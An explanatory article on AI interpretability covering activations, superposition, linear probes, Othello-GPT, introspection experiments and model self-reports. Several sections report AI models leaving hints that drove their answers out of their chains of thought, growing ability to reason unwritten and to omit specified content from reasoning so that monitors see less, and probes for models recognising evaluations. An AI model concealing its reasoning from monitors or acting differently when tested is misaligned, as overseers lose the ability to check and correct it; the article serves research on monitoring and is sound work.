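# Whether AI systems' internal representations can be exported in a form others can read

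## What it means to export an internal state

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Between input and output, the network produces many intermediate numbers, which make up its internal state. Interpretability is the study of what these states represent and how they lead to the output. Exporting an internal state means turning it into something that people or programs outside the model can read and check, such as a label, a list of words, a diagram or a paragraph of English.

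Researchers want such exports because a model's answers show only part of how it reached them. Two models can get the same test score while one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails elsewhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A user can ask the model to explain itself, but the same network produces the explanation, which may be wrong or leave out what matters.

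### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, so the list at "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. It also has a small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

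An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes one piece of its input. Many interpretability tools take their activations from the residual stream, the running list at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If h₀ is a token's embedding, then each layer ℓ performs the update

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of attention) + (output of MLP),

leaving aside a rescaling step. The stream at any layer is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. The list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones.

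### Copying and translating

"Export" covers two tasks, one much harder than the other. The easier one is copying the numbers. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can save its activations to a file and load them back later without loss. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the brain, whose internal states are much harder to observe or change. A model with 96 layers and a stream of 10,000 numbers at each layer produces about a million numbers per token, which is a manageable amount. The usual obstacle is permission, since companies that sell access to a model often do not give out its activations.

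The other job is translating the numbers for a reader, and a perfect copy helps little with that. Unlike a spreadsheet, an activation has no column headings, so a value of 0.73 in position 2,114 means nothing by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that an engineer could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every part of the network that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, even though the numbers in the file would all be different. What a number means depends on how the rest of the network uses it, and a translation has to recover that relationship. The result, whatever form it takes, is a readout.

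### Features as directions

Many translation tools are based on the idea that concepts correspond to directions. A list of three numbers picks out a point in a room, and a direction is an arrow in that room. A list of 10,000 numbers works the same way in a space with 10,000 dimensions. A feature is a direction treated as standing for one concept, such as "is written in French", and how far an activation extends along that direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. Well-known early evidence came from word embeddings, where subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Barez and colleagues collect much more evidence, along with counterexamples in which networks store information in curved or otherwise nonlinear forms. They treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

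In language models, a concept rarely seems to have a unit to itself, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

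*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny network that had to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because the arrows overlap, one active feature looks like faint traces of others, an effect called interference. The benefit of storing more features outweighs this interference when features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

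When several features are active at once, information can be lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of three features represented by arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative, a simple filter sets them to zero, and the recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, just as it would be if none were active, so no tool that reads the activation could tell the two cases apart. That large language models represent features this way is still a hypothesis, since units that respond to several concepts can also arise for other reasons. The hypothesis is nonetheless the main motivation for sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of feature directions from a model's activations.

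### A worked example with three numbers

Imagine a network whose residual stream has only three numbers, and in which the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A French sentence produces the activation (1.2, 1.6, 0.5). To read the feature, take the dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.0.

An English sentence produces (0.4, −0.3, 0.5), and the same calculation gives 0.24 − 0.24 + 0 = 0, so the readout separates the two languages.

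Suppose the next word must be either "chien" or "dog", and the network's last step scores "chien" higher than "dog" by the second number in the list. For the English sentence that number is −0.3, so "dog" is ahead. Adding two units of the French direction changes the activation to (1.6, 1.3, 0.5), and "chien" now leads by 1.3. This shift is predictable because each unit of French adds 0.8 to the second number. Under the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, the chance of "chien" rises from 43% to 79%.

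Adding to a feature in this way is called steering. Removing a feature is called ablation. If we subtract the two units of French from the French sentence's activation, (0, 0, 0.5) remains, and "chien" no longer has its lead of 1.6. Both are forms of intervention, which means changing an internal state and observing whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. Intervention tests the explanation because the prediction may fail in a real network, where many later layers transform the altered state before it reaches the output.

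The example can also show interference between features. With three numbers, only three directions can be at right angles to each other, so some features must overlap if there are more than three. If the network stores "legal text" along (0.6, 0, 0.8), an English contract with the activation (1.2, 0, 1.6) gives a French reading of 0.72, although it contains no French. Subtracting 0.8 from every reading and discarding negative results would remove this false signal, but it would also shrink the true French reading from 2.0 to 1.2.

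### What a readout can be right or wrong about

A reader may want to know which internal state is present, what it contributes to the output, or why the model acted as it did. These questions need different evidence. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", which showed the researchers which internal state was present. When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence of what the Texas feature had been contributing.

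"Texas is active" is an identifying claim, while "Texas is what leads the model to Austin" is a characterizing claim, as is any statement about why a model acted. These causal claims are the hardest to establish, even after a successful intervention. Šekrst and Geld note that a state that responds to steering could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning toward a certain output, and that each would move the model's behavior in the same direction.

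An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the state does in producing the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

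An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would signal correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. They conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because raters who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or type of input. The warning matters most for readouts in fluent English. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, find that explanations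 written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

A readout is easiest to check when there is ground truth, an independent record of the fact it is supposed to report. Researchers can check the French feature by looking at the sentence, but for a hidden goal they usually have nothing to look at. Šekrst and Geld observe that the only ground truth in such cases is a goal that researchers have deliberately trained into a test model, and a model in commercial use has no such record.

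### Why presence does not show use

A state can contain information that the model doesn't use. In the three-number network, suppose the third number tracks how formal the text is. A tool could read formality from it perfectly, but the last step uses only the second number, so formality doesn't affect the choice between "chien" and "dog".

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a case of this in BERT, an early language model from Google. They used a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict one chosen property from activations. Their probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then deleted this information by training one classifier after another and removing the directions each relied on, until no new classifier beat guessing. BERT's accuracy at predicting words stayed at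 about 94%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut that accuracy to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so the number of directions removed does not explain the whole drop. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, deleting the information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by a little under one percentage point, so whether BERT uses that information can depend on the task.

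The gap appears in newer models too. In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the cases where the model had answered wrongly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features used by a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma 2 9B with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Ablating 16 features that were in both groups flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features used only by the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. On statements held back for testing, the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%, so the exact sizes should be treated with some caution, but random features again had almost no effect.

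Conversely, a state can affect the output even when the available tools read nothing useful from it, so a failed readout is weak evidence that the state holds no information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer states changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count in those states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar result in language models. In five of the 72 combinations of task and model tested, adding a vector to the network steered its output even though three different decoding methods had failed to find the answer.

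The main question about exported states is whether an outside tool can communicate what the model's own account cannot. A tool might reveal how the model has organized the information in its input and which parts it uses, including anything unverbalized, meaning represented inside the model but absent from its output and written reasoning. It cannot supply new facts about the input because, as *Before the Choice* (2026) notes, the complete input to a deterministic model already constrains the activations that follow. A readout that only repeats the prompt, or tells us what the model would have said if asked, does not go beyond what we could learn without the tool. The natural baseline is therefore the model's self-report. The comparison also depends on whether that report reflects any privileged access, an ability to learn something about its own states that an outside observer with comparable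 resources could not.

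## Asking the model itself

The easiest way to learn about a model's internal state is to ask the model. The answer is in plain English and requires no access to activations, but its value as evidence depends on how the model produces it. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades, and their experiments show how to test self-reports fairly.

### What people can report about themselves

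In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their own judgments. When asked why they did something, they rely on the context and on general beliefs about how people decide, so their explanation can be convincing but false. A model may do something similar. When asked how it adds two numbers, Claude describes the method taught in school, which isn't the one it uses. Šekrst and Geld, who review the human research, note Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that the evidence compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, so it could not establish which mental processes any particular person could observe. The evidence still supports the weaker conclusion that a coherent report isn't necessarily accurate.

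In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues reported experiments on "choice blindness". They asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one on some trials, and then asked participants to explain their choice. Many did not notice the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and those given when no swap had occurred. They could tell that the explanations for swapped faces were wrong only because they had a separate record of the original choice.

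In a 2021 study with a brain-computer interface, however, Rebouillat and colleagues found that participants' reports reflected both internal evidence about the decision and outside feedback. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak, and participants could be very confident in reports that were wrong.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon considered people's reports more reliable when they describe information they were already attending to during a task than when they explain why they acted, which requires further inference. Someone multiplying in their head can probably tell you which digits they are holding in mind, but may be wrong about why they chose that method. Consistent with this distinction, a 2011 analysis of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on how accurately people did a task, but having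 to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance.

The distinction resembles the one between identifying and characterizing claims. It suggests that a model's statements about what it was representing deserve somewhat more trust than its statements about why it acted, though either could be false. A model may also be able to report only some of what it represents.

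### Hints that go unmentioned

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a format called a chain of thought. It looks like a person thinking aloud and often improves the answer. But the model can be rewarded for a correct answer whether or not the written steps describe how it got there.

One way to check a model's chain of thought is to alter it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted errors into them, and the answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it did not depend on the steps as written. Another way is to ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint favoring one option. If the answer changes to that option when the hint is present, the hint caused the change, and a faithful account should include it. Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models acted on such hints but left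 them out of their chains of thought.

The comparison between the two runs serves the same purpose as Johansson's record of the original choice. It gives the researcher one fact about what caused the answer that doesn't come from the model's own account, but it tests only that fact. A chain of thought that omits a hint may still record other steps the model relied on, and the failure rates of models from 2023 and 2025 are weak evidence about the rates in current ones.

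### Reasoning that models leave unwritten

Even with these flaws, written reasoning became an important safety tool, because a person or another model can scan it for signs of intended misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but called it imperfect and possibly fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave some reassuring evidence. A model that has trouble controlling what it writes in its reasoning should also have trouble keeping incriminating steps out of it.

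The outlook was worse by the end of the year. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that predicted text better after their initial training (lower perplexity) were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

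The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the UK government, reached a similar view from testing models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

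One of the institute's tests measured the hardest mathematics problems a model could solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave explicit instructions in this test and has no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use, so the results show how much a model could leave unwritten, which may be more than it usually does.

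*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post from December 5, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing how to move beyond monitoring chains of thought. If a model can do work that would take a student 40 minutes without writing anything down, a monitor that reads only text may have nothing to inspect except the answer.

### Injecting a concept

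Asking a model afterward what it had been doing would help only if the model can detect something about its own states. Testing whether it can requires knowing what state it was in, so in 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created the state artificially. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026), a critique, rebuilt the experiment for models with public weights.

The researchers first need a vector for a concept such as sushi. They have the model process the request "tell me something about sushi" and save the activation at the word "sushi", h. They do the same for every word on a list of 32, and subtract the average of all the activations, μ, so that what remains is specific to sushi. Then they usually scale the result to a length of one:

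v = (h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖.

Next, the researchers tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and will do so on only some trials. The prompt ends by asking the model what it detects. On an injection trial, they add α times v to the residual stream at the positions of this final question, where α sets the strength. This is steering, as with the French direction in the three-number network. The text is identical on both kinds of trial, so the model cannot detect the injection from the text.

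Detection means reporting an injection on a trial that had one. Reporting one on a control trial is a false alarm. Hits are evidence of detection only if false alarms are rare, since a model that always answered yes would score every hit. The model answers in the first token of its reply. Injected concepts tend to leak into a model's writing, so if it answered later, it could infer the injection from having already started writing about sushi, for example. The model also has to name the concept, which is a separate and harder task.

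Lindsey found that some Claude models detected a portion of the injections and gave few false alarms. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, but not in Qwen2.5 72B, which almost never reported an injection. They point out that, by this measure, Llama would be substantially more introspective than the Claude model Lindsey tested. Theia Vogel obtained the effect in another Qwen model with suitable prompting. Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen2.5 32B model for the task, and it detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Their result shows that training can create the ability, but not that ordinary models already have it.

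Naming the concept has proved more difficult. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something has happened but can't reliably identify what, and often guess common words. A readout that shows only that some concept is present is far less useful than one that identifies it.

### Detecting an injection or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues question even the detection result. Lindsey's experiment had only normal trials and injection trials, so "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show which of these the model detected.

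They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model toward a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi." A model that detects changes to its activations should not report an injection here, but a model sensitive to anything unusual might. The table shows how often three models reported an injected thought when their only choices were "injection" and "no injection".

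| Model | Control trials | Injection trials | Gaslight trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Google's Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often in gaslight trials, where the prompt only talked about an obsession, as when the researchers injected something. These figures come from the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best, so they overstate how well the models usually do, and they vary a lot between concepts. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which reproduced Lindsey's result most clearly, also labeled gaslight trials as injections.

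This might be unfair to the models, since they couldn't answer that the prompt was the odd part. When the researchers added that option, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance with one wording of the instructions. With another, it attributed 40% of real injections to an injection and 38% to the prompt. On gaslight trials, it chose "injection" 17% of the time, "prompt" 28%, and "nothing" 55%. So it was somewhat sensitive to the difference, but when it reported interference on a real injection, it attributed it to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

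The authors conclude that success in the original experiment is not enough to establish introspection. They don't conclude that models lack it, and they think training could probably teach a model to distinguish the two kinds of trial. They also tested open models rather than Claude, so Claude might do better.

Passing the harder test wouldn't satisfy them either, because they think introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation, meaning that the model must have a state that represents something about another of its states. Suppose that an injection makes an activation unusually large, and that a simple rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size passes a threshold. The rule could be highly accurate without monitoring anything as a state of the model. Researchers would have to examine the mechanism inside the model to tell such a rule from real monitoring.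 The second-order requirement matters less to someone who only wants to know what a state contains. A report produced by a simple rule would still be useful if it were accurate and contained information that outsiders couldn't easily find out.

### Whether the model knows something outsiders don't

That last requirement is privileged access, which has proved easy to overestimate. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) derived labels from a model's own activations, gave the model examples of sentences with their labels, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well above chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its internal states.

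Singh and colleagues checked whether a model could infer the labels from the text alone. In one version of the task, the labels came from a probe that detected ethical violations, so a model could succeed just by recognizing unethical behavior in the text. When they shuffled the training labels before fitting the probe, which left a real but arbitrary direction in the activations, the model's accuracy fell nearly to that of always guessing the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the direction along which activations varied most. A simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model.

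They found the same problem in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models to predict how strongly their activations favored a fact they had learned, such as Paris being France's capital, over a false claim in the prompt. On one set of labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names from the prompt reached 57%. These controls show that the original results did not require privileged access, but they don't rule out that a better version of the task could reveal it.

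Plunkett and colleagues designed such a test in 2025, and Singh and colleagues consider it the most carefully controlled positive result. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo to buy. Each person gave five attributes random weights, and the models saw example choices but never the weights. When the models were asked in a separate conversation how much each attribute mattered, their answers correlated with the weights actually driving their choices (r = 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect). Untrained versions of the models could not guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. After the models were trained on examples of accurate self-report, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 on new kinds of choice.

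These models evidently had information about themselves that was not in the prompt. But it may have been a fact about their preferences stored during training, rather than something that came from the decision process as it ran. An outsider could also estimate the weights from enough of the models' choices, which is how the researchers measured them.

Other results are negative. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, than at predicting that of other models. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

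### Training a model to explain itself

If models don't describe their internal states well by default, perhaps they can learn to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models on explanations that other interpretability tools had produced. They kept the model under study, the target, fixed and trained a second model, the explainer, to answer questions about it. The explainer can start as a copy of the target or as a different model. They count it as privileged access if the copy does better than the different model.

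The explainers' main task was to describe features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from Llama 3.1 8B. Labels for these features came from a public database. The explainer receives a feature's vector in place of a word's embedding and describes what kind of input activates the feature. The researchers tested it on 1,550 features held out of training, and another language model scored how closely each description matched the label. They also tested the explainers on complete activations, which they had not been trained on. No labels exist for these, so the score is the correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the actual activity. Both scores are out of 100.

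| Explainer | Held-out features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random initial mapping | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained mapping | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

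Training clearly helped, and the copy beat both Qwen and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. With only 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

But the copy had no clear advantage over Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has special knowledge of itself, and fits better with an explanation that Singh and colleagues give for results of this kind. A model can use its own vectors directly because it already works in that activation space, while a different model first has to learn how the two spaces correspond. On this view, the advantage follows from the architecture and requires no separate capacity for introspection. The results for the 70B model support this. Its activations differ in length from the target's, so it needs a mapping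 from the target's space to its own, and pre-training that mapping raised its score on complete activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Li and colleagues also attribute the differences to how similar the models' activations are, but they still call the advantage privileged access. The success of Llama 3 8B counts against privileged access under a stricter definition, based on what a comparably equipped outsider could learn.

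The other two tasks were about causes, and Qwen3 8B was the target. In one, the researchers took activations from a sentence like "Rome is the capital of" and inserted them into the model as it processed "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the next word would change, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen got the whole answer right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B and 5% for Qwen without training.

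The remaining task again used hints. The explainer was given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. The researchers built the prompts so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases and got 8.9% of the full answers right. After training, it got 83% right and Llama got 58%.

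This gap is much wider than the one in the capitals task, and mismatched activation spaces don't readily explain it, because the explainer receives only text. A more likely reason is self-simulation, which Singh and colleagues discuss in connection with an earlier experiment. A copy of Qwen can work out how it would respond to the question and report the result. This gives it an advantage over a different model reading the same prompt, but not over a person who can run Qwen. That person can ask the question with and without the hint and compare the responses, as the researchers did to obtain the correct answers.

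Trained self-explanation is useful where the original tools are slow or expensive. It may also correct some of their errors, since the copy's descriptions predicted the activity of held-out features slightly better than the database labels did, scoring 45.1 against 43.3. But the training data has to come from methods that don't depend on the model's own explanations, and Li and colleagues advise checking those explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

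## Probes: reading a board position out of a game-playing network

Probes predict a chosen property directly from activations, so they avoid some of the problems of self-report. One of the clearest demonstrations uses probes to predict the board position from the activations of a network trained on the board game Othello. Anyone can check the predictions by replaying the game.

### A network that sees only moves

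In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A single move can flip discs in several directions, so you have to work through the flips to get the position from a list of moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its residual stream is 512 numbers long. The training data did not describe the rules or the board. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A network trained on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves still had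 an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

The researchers tried to read the board from the network's activations to find out whether it was tracking the position or relying on common sequences of moves.

### How a linear probe works

For each square, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh),

where h is the activation after the latest move and W is a table of learned weights. W has three rows, for "black", "white" and "empty". The dot product of each row with h gives a score, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. Covering all 64 squares takes 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights.

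To train the probe, researchers run the network on many games and save its activations, while an ordinary program replays the moves and records the true state of every square. They then adjust W to reduce the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the probe gives to the true state. This penalty is 0.36 when p is 70% and 2.30 when p is 10%. The network's own weights stay fixed. Finally, the researchers measure the probe's accuracy on positions not used to train it.

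The linear probes did poorly, with error rates above 20% at every layer. Probes on an untrained network did only a little worse, at about 27%, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, which puts an extra layer between the activation and the scores:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h)),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Its error rate fell to 1.7% at the best layer. A probe this flexible might have worked out the board by itself from traces of the moves, but in that case it should also have succeeded on the untrained network, where its error rate was about 26%. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a nonlinear form.

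### "Mine" and "yours"

The labels were the problem. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and that a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of that player. Linear probes reached about 99% accuracy from the middle layers on with the new labels, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

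The coding matters so much because a linear probe can add multiples of two values but can't multiply them together. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1, so a linear probe can't get the color from m and t. It could still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that did this perfectly and guessed every color would score about 53% + 47%/2 = 76%, close to what the linear black-and-white probes achieved.

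Even 99% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probe with a baseline board in which no disc ever flips. The "mine" and "yours" probe recovered 92% of the possible improvement over that baseline, so it does read the effects of the flips. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found evidence of the board layout in all seven language models they trained on Othello.

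### Editing the board

The probe's 64 answers together describe a board position, which a reader can compare with the real one square by square. A match shows that the network represents the board. Researchers tested whether the network uses this representation to choose moves by changing the represented position and checking whether the predicted moves changed accordingly.

Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe decoded a different state for one chosen square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach (2.59 to 0.06), which the network could not have seen in training.

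Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream at each layer, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc from the represented board, and the errors fell to 0.02. These results are strong evidence because the explanation predicts a specific set of moves, which an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce.

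However, the network may use more than its board representation. From about the middle of the game, it often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the probe needs to read the whole board correctly. Edits to the board representation still work on these late positions, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network also uses a simpler method alongside it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

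An accurate probe may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If the real task is to label words by part of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be 17 and "run" always 4. Because the labels are random, a language model would not have learned them, and a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

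If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 85% on random labels, its selectivity is 95 − 85 = 10 points. This means the probe can memorize so well that its 95% is weak evidence of how the model represents parts of speech, not that only 10% of the information is genuine. In the paper's experiments on ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26 points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

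Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to test for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a chain of thought will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained new probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The original probes did better in all 50 comparisons.

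### Deleting what the probe found

Selectivity can't show whether the model uses the information. That is the purpose of amnesic probing, the deletion test that Elazar and colleagues ran on BERT. If w is the direction that a probe relies on, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

which leaves nothing along w. In the three-number network, the third number tracked formality, so w = (0, 0, 1), and the French sentence's activation changes from (1.2, 1.6, 0.5) to (1.2, 1.6, 0). A probe can no longer read formality, but "chien" keeps its lead of 1.6, so the test finds no sign that the network uses formality here.

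Real models spread a property over many directions. Researchers had to delete 585 directions from BERT to remove detailed part-of-speech information, and deleting that many could easily damage something else. They checked for this by giving the deleted labels back to the model in explicit form and retraining its last step. Word-prediction accuracy recovered from 12% to 93%, which suggests that the missing labels account for most of the damage. In the same test on grammatical relations between words, accuracy recovered to only 74%, so deleting those relations had removed other useful information too. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much deleting the property hurt word prediction.

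A deletion that changes nothing is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may have a second copy of the information or another way to reach the same output.

### Probes for being tested

A program can calculate the state of an Othello board, but no existing program can do the same for deception or for whether a model represents its situation as a test. Researchers have to train probes on examples that stand in for these properties, and the probes may pick up anything else the examples share.

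Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama 3.3 70B from pairs of short exchanges. In a typical pair, the user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the reply is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe's direction is the average difference between the two versions' activations. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random test prompt above a random ordinary one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their preferred probe scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. It also flagged as test-like 94% of prompts from one set of safety tests and all from another.

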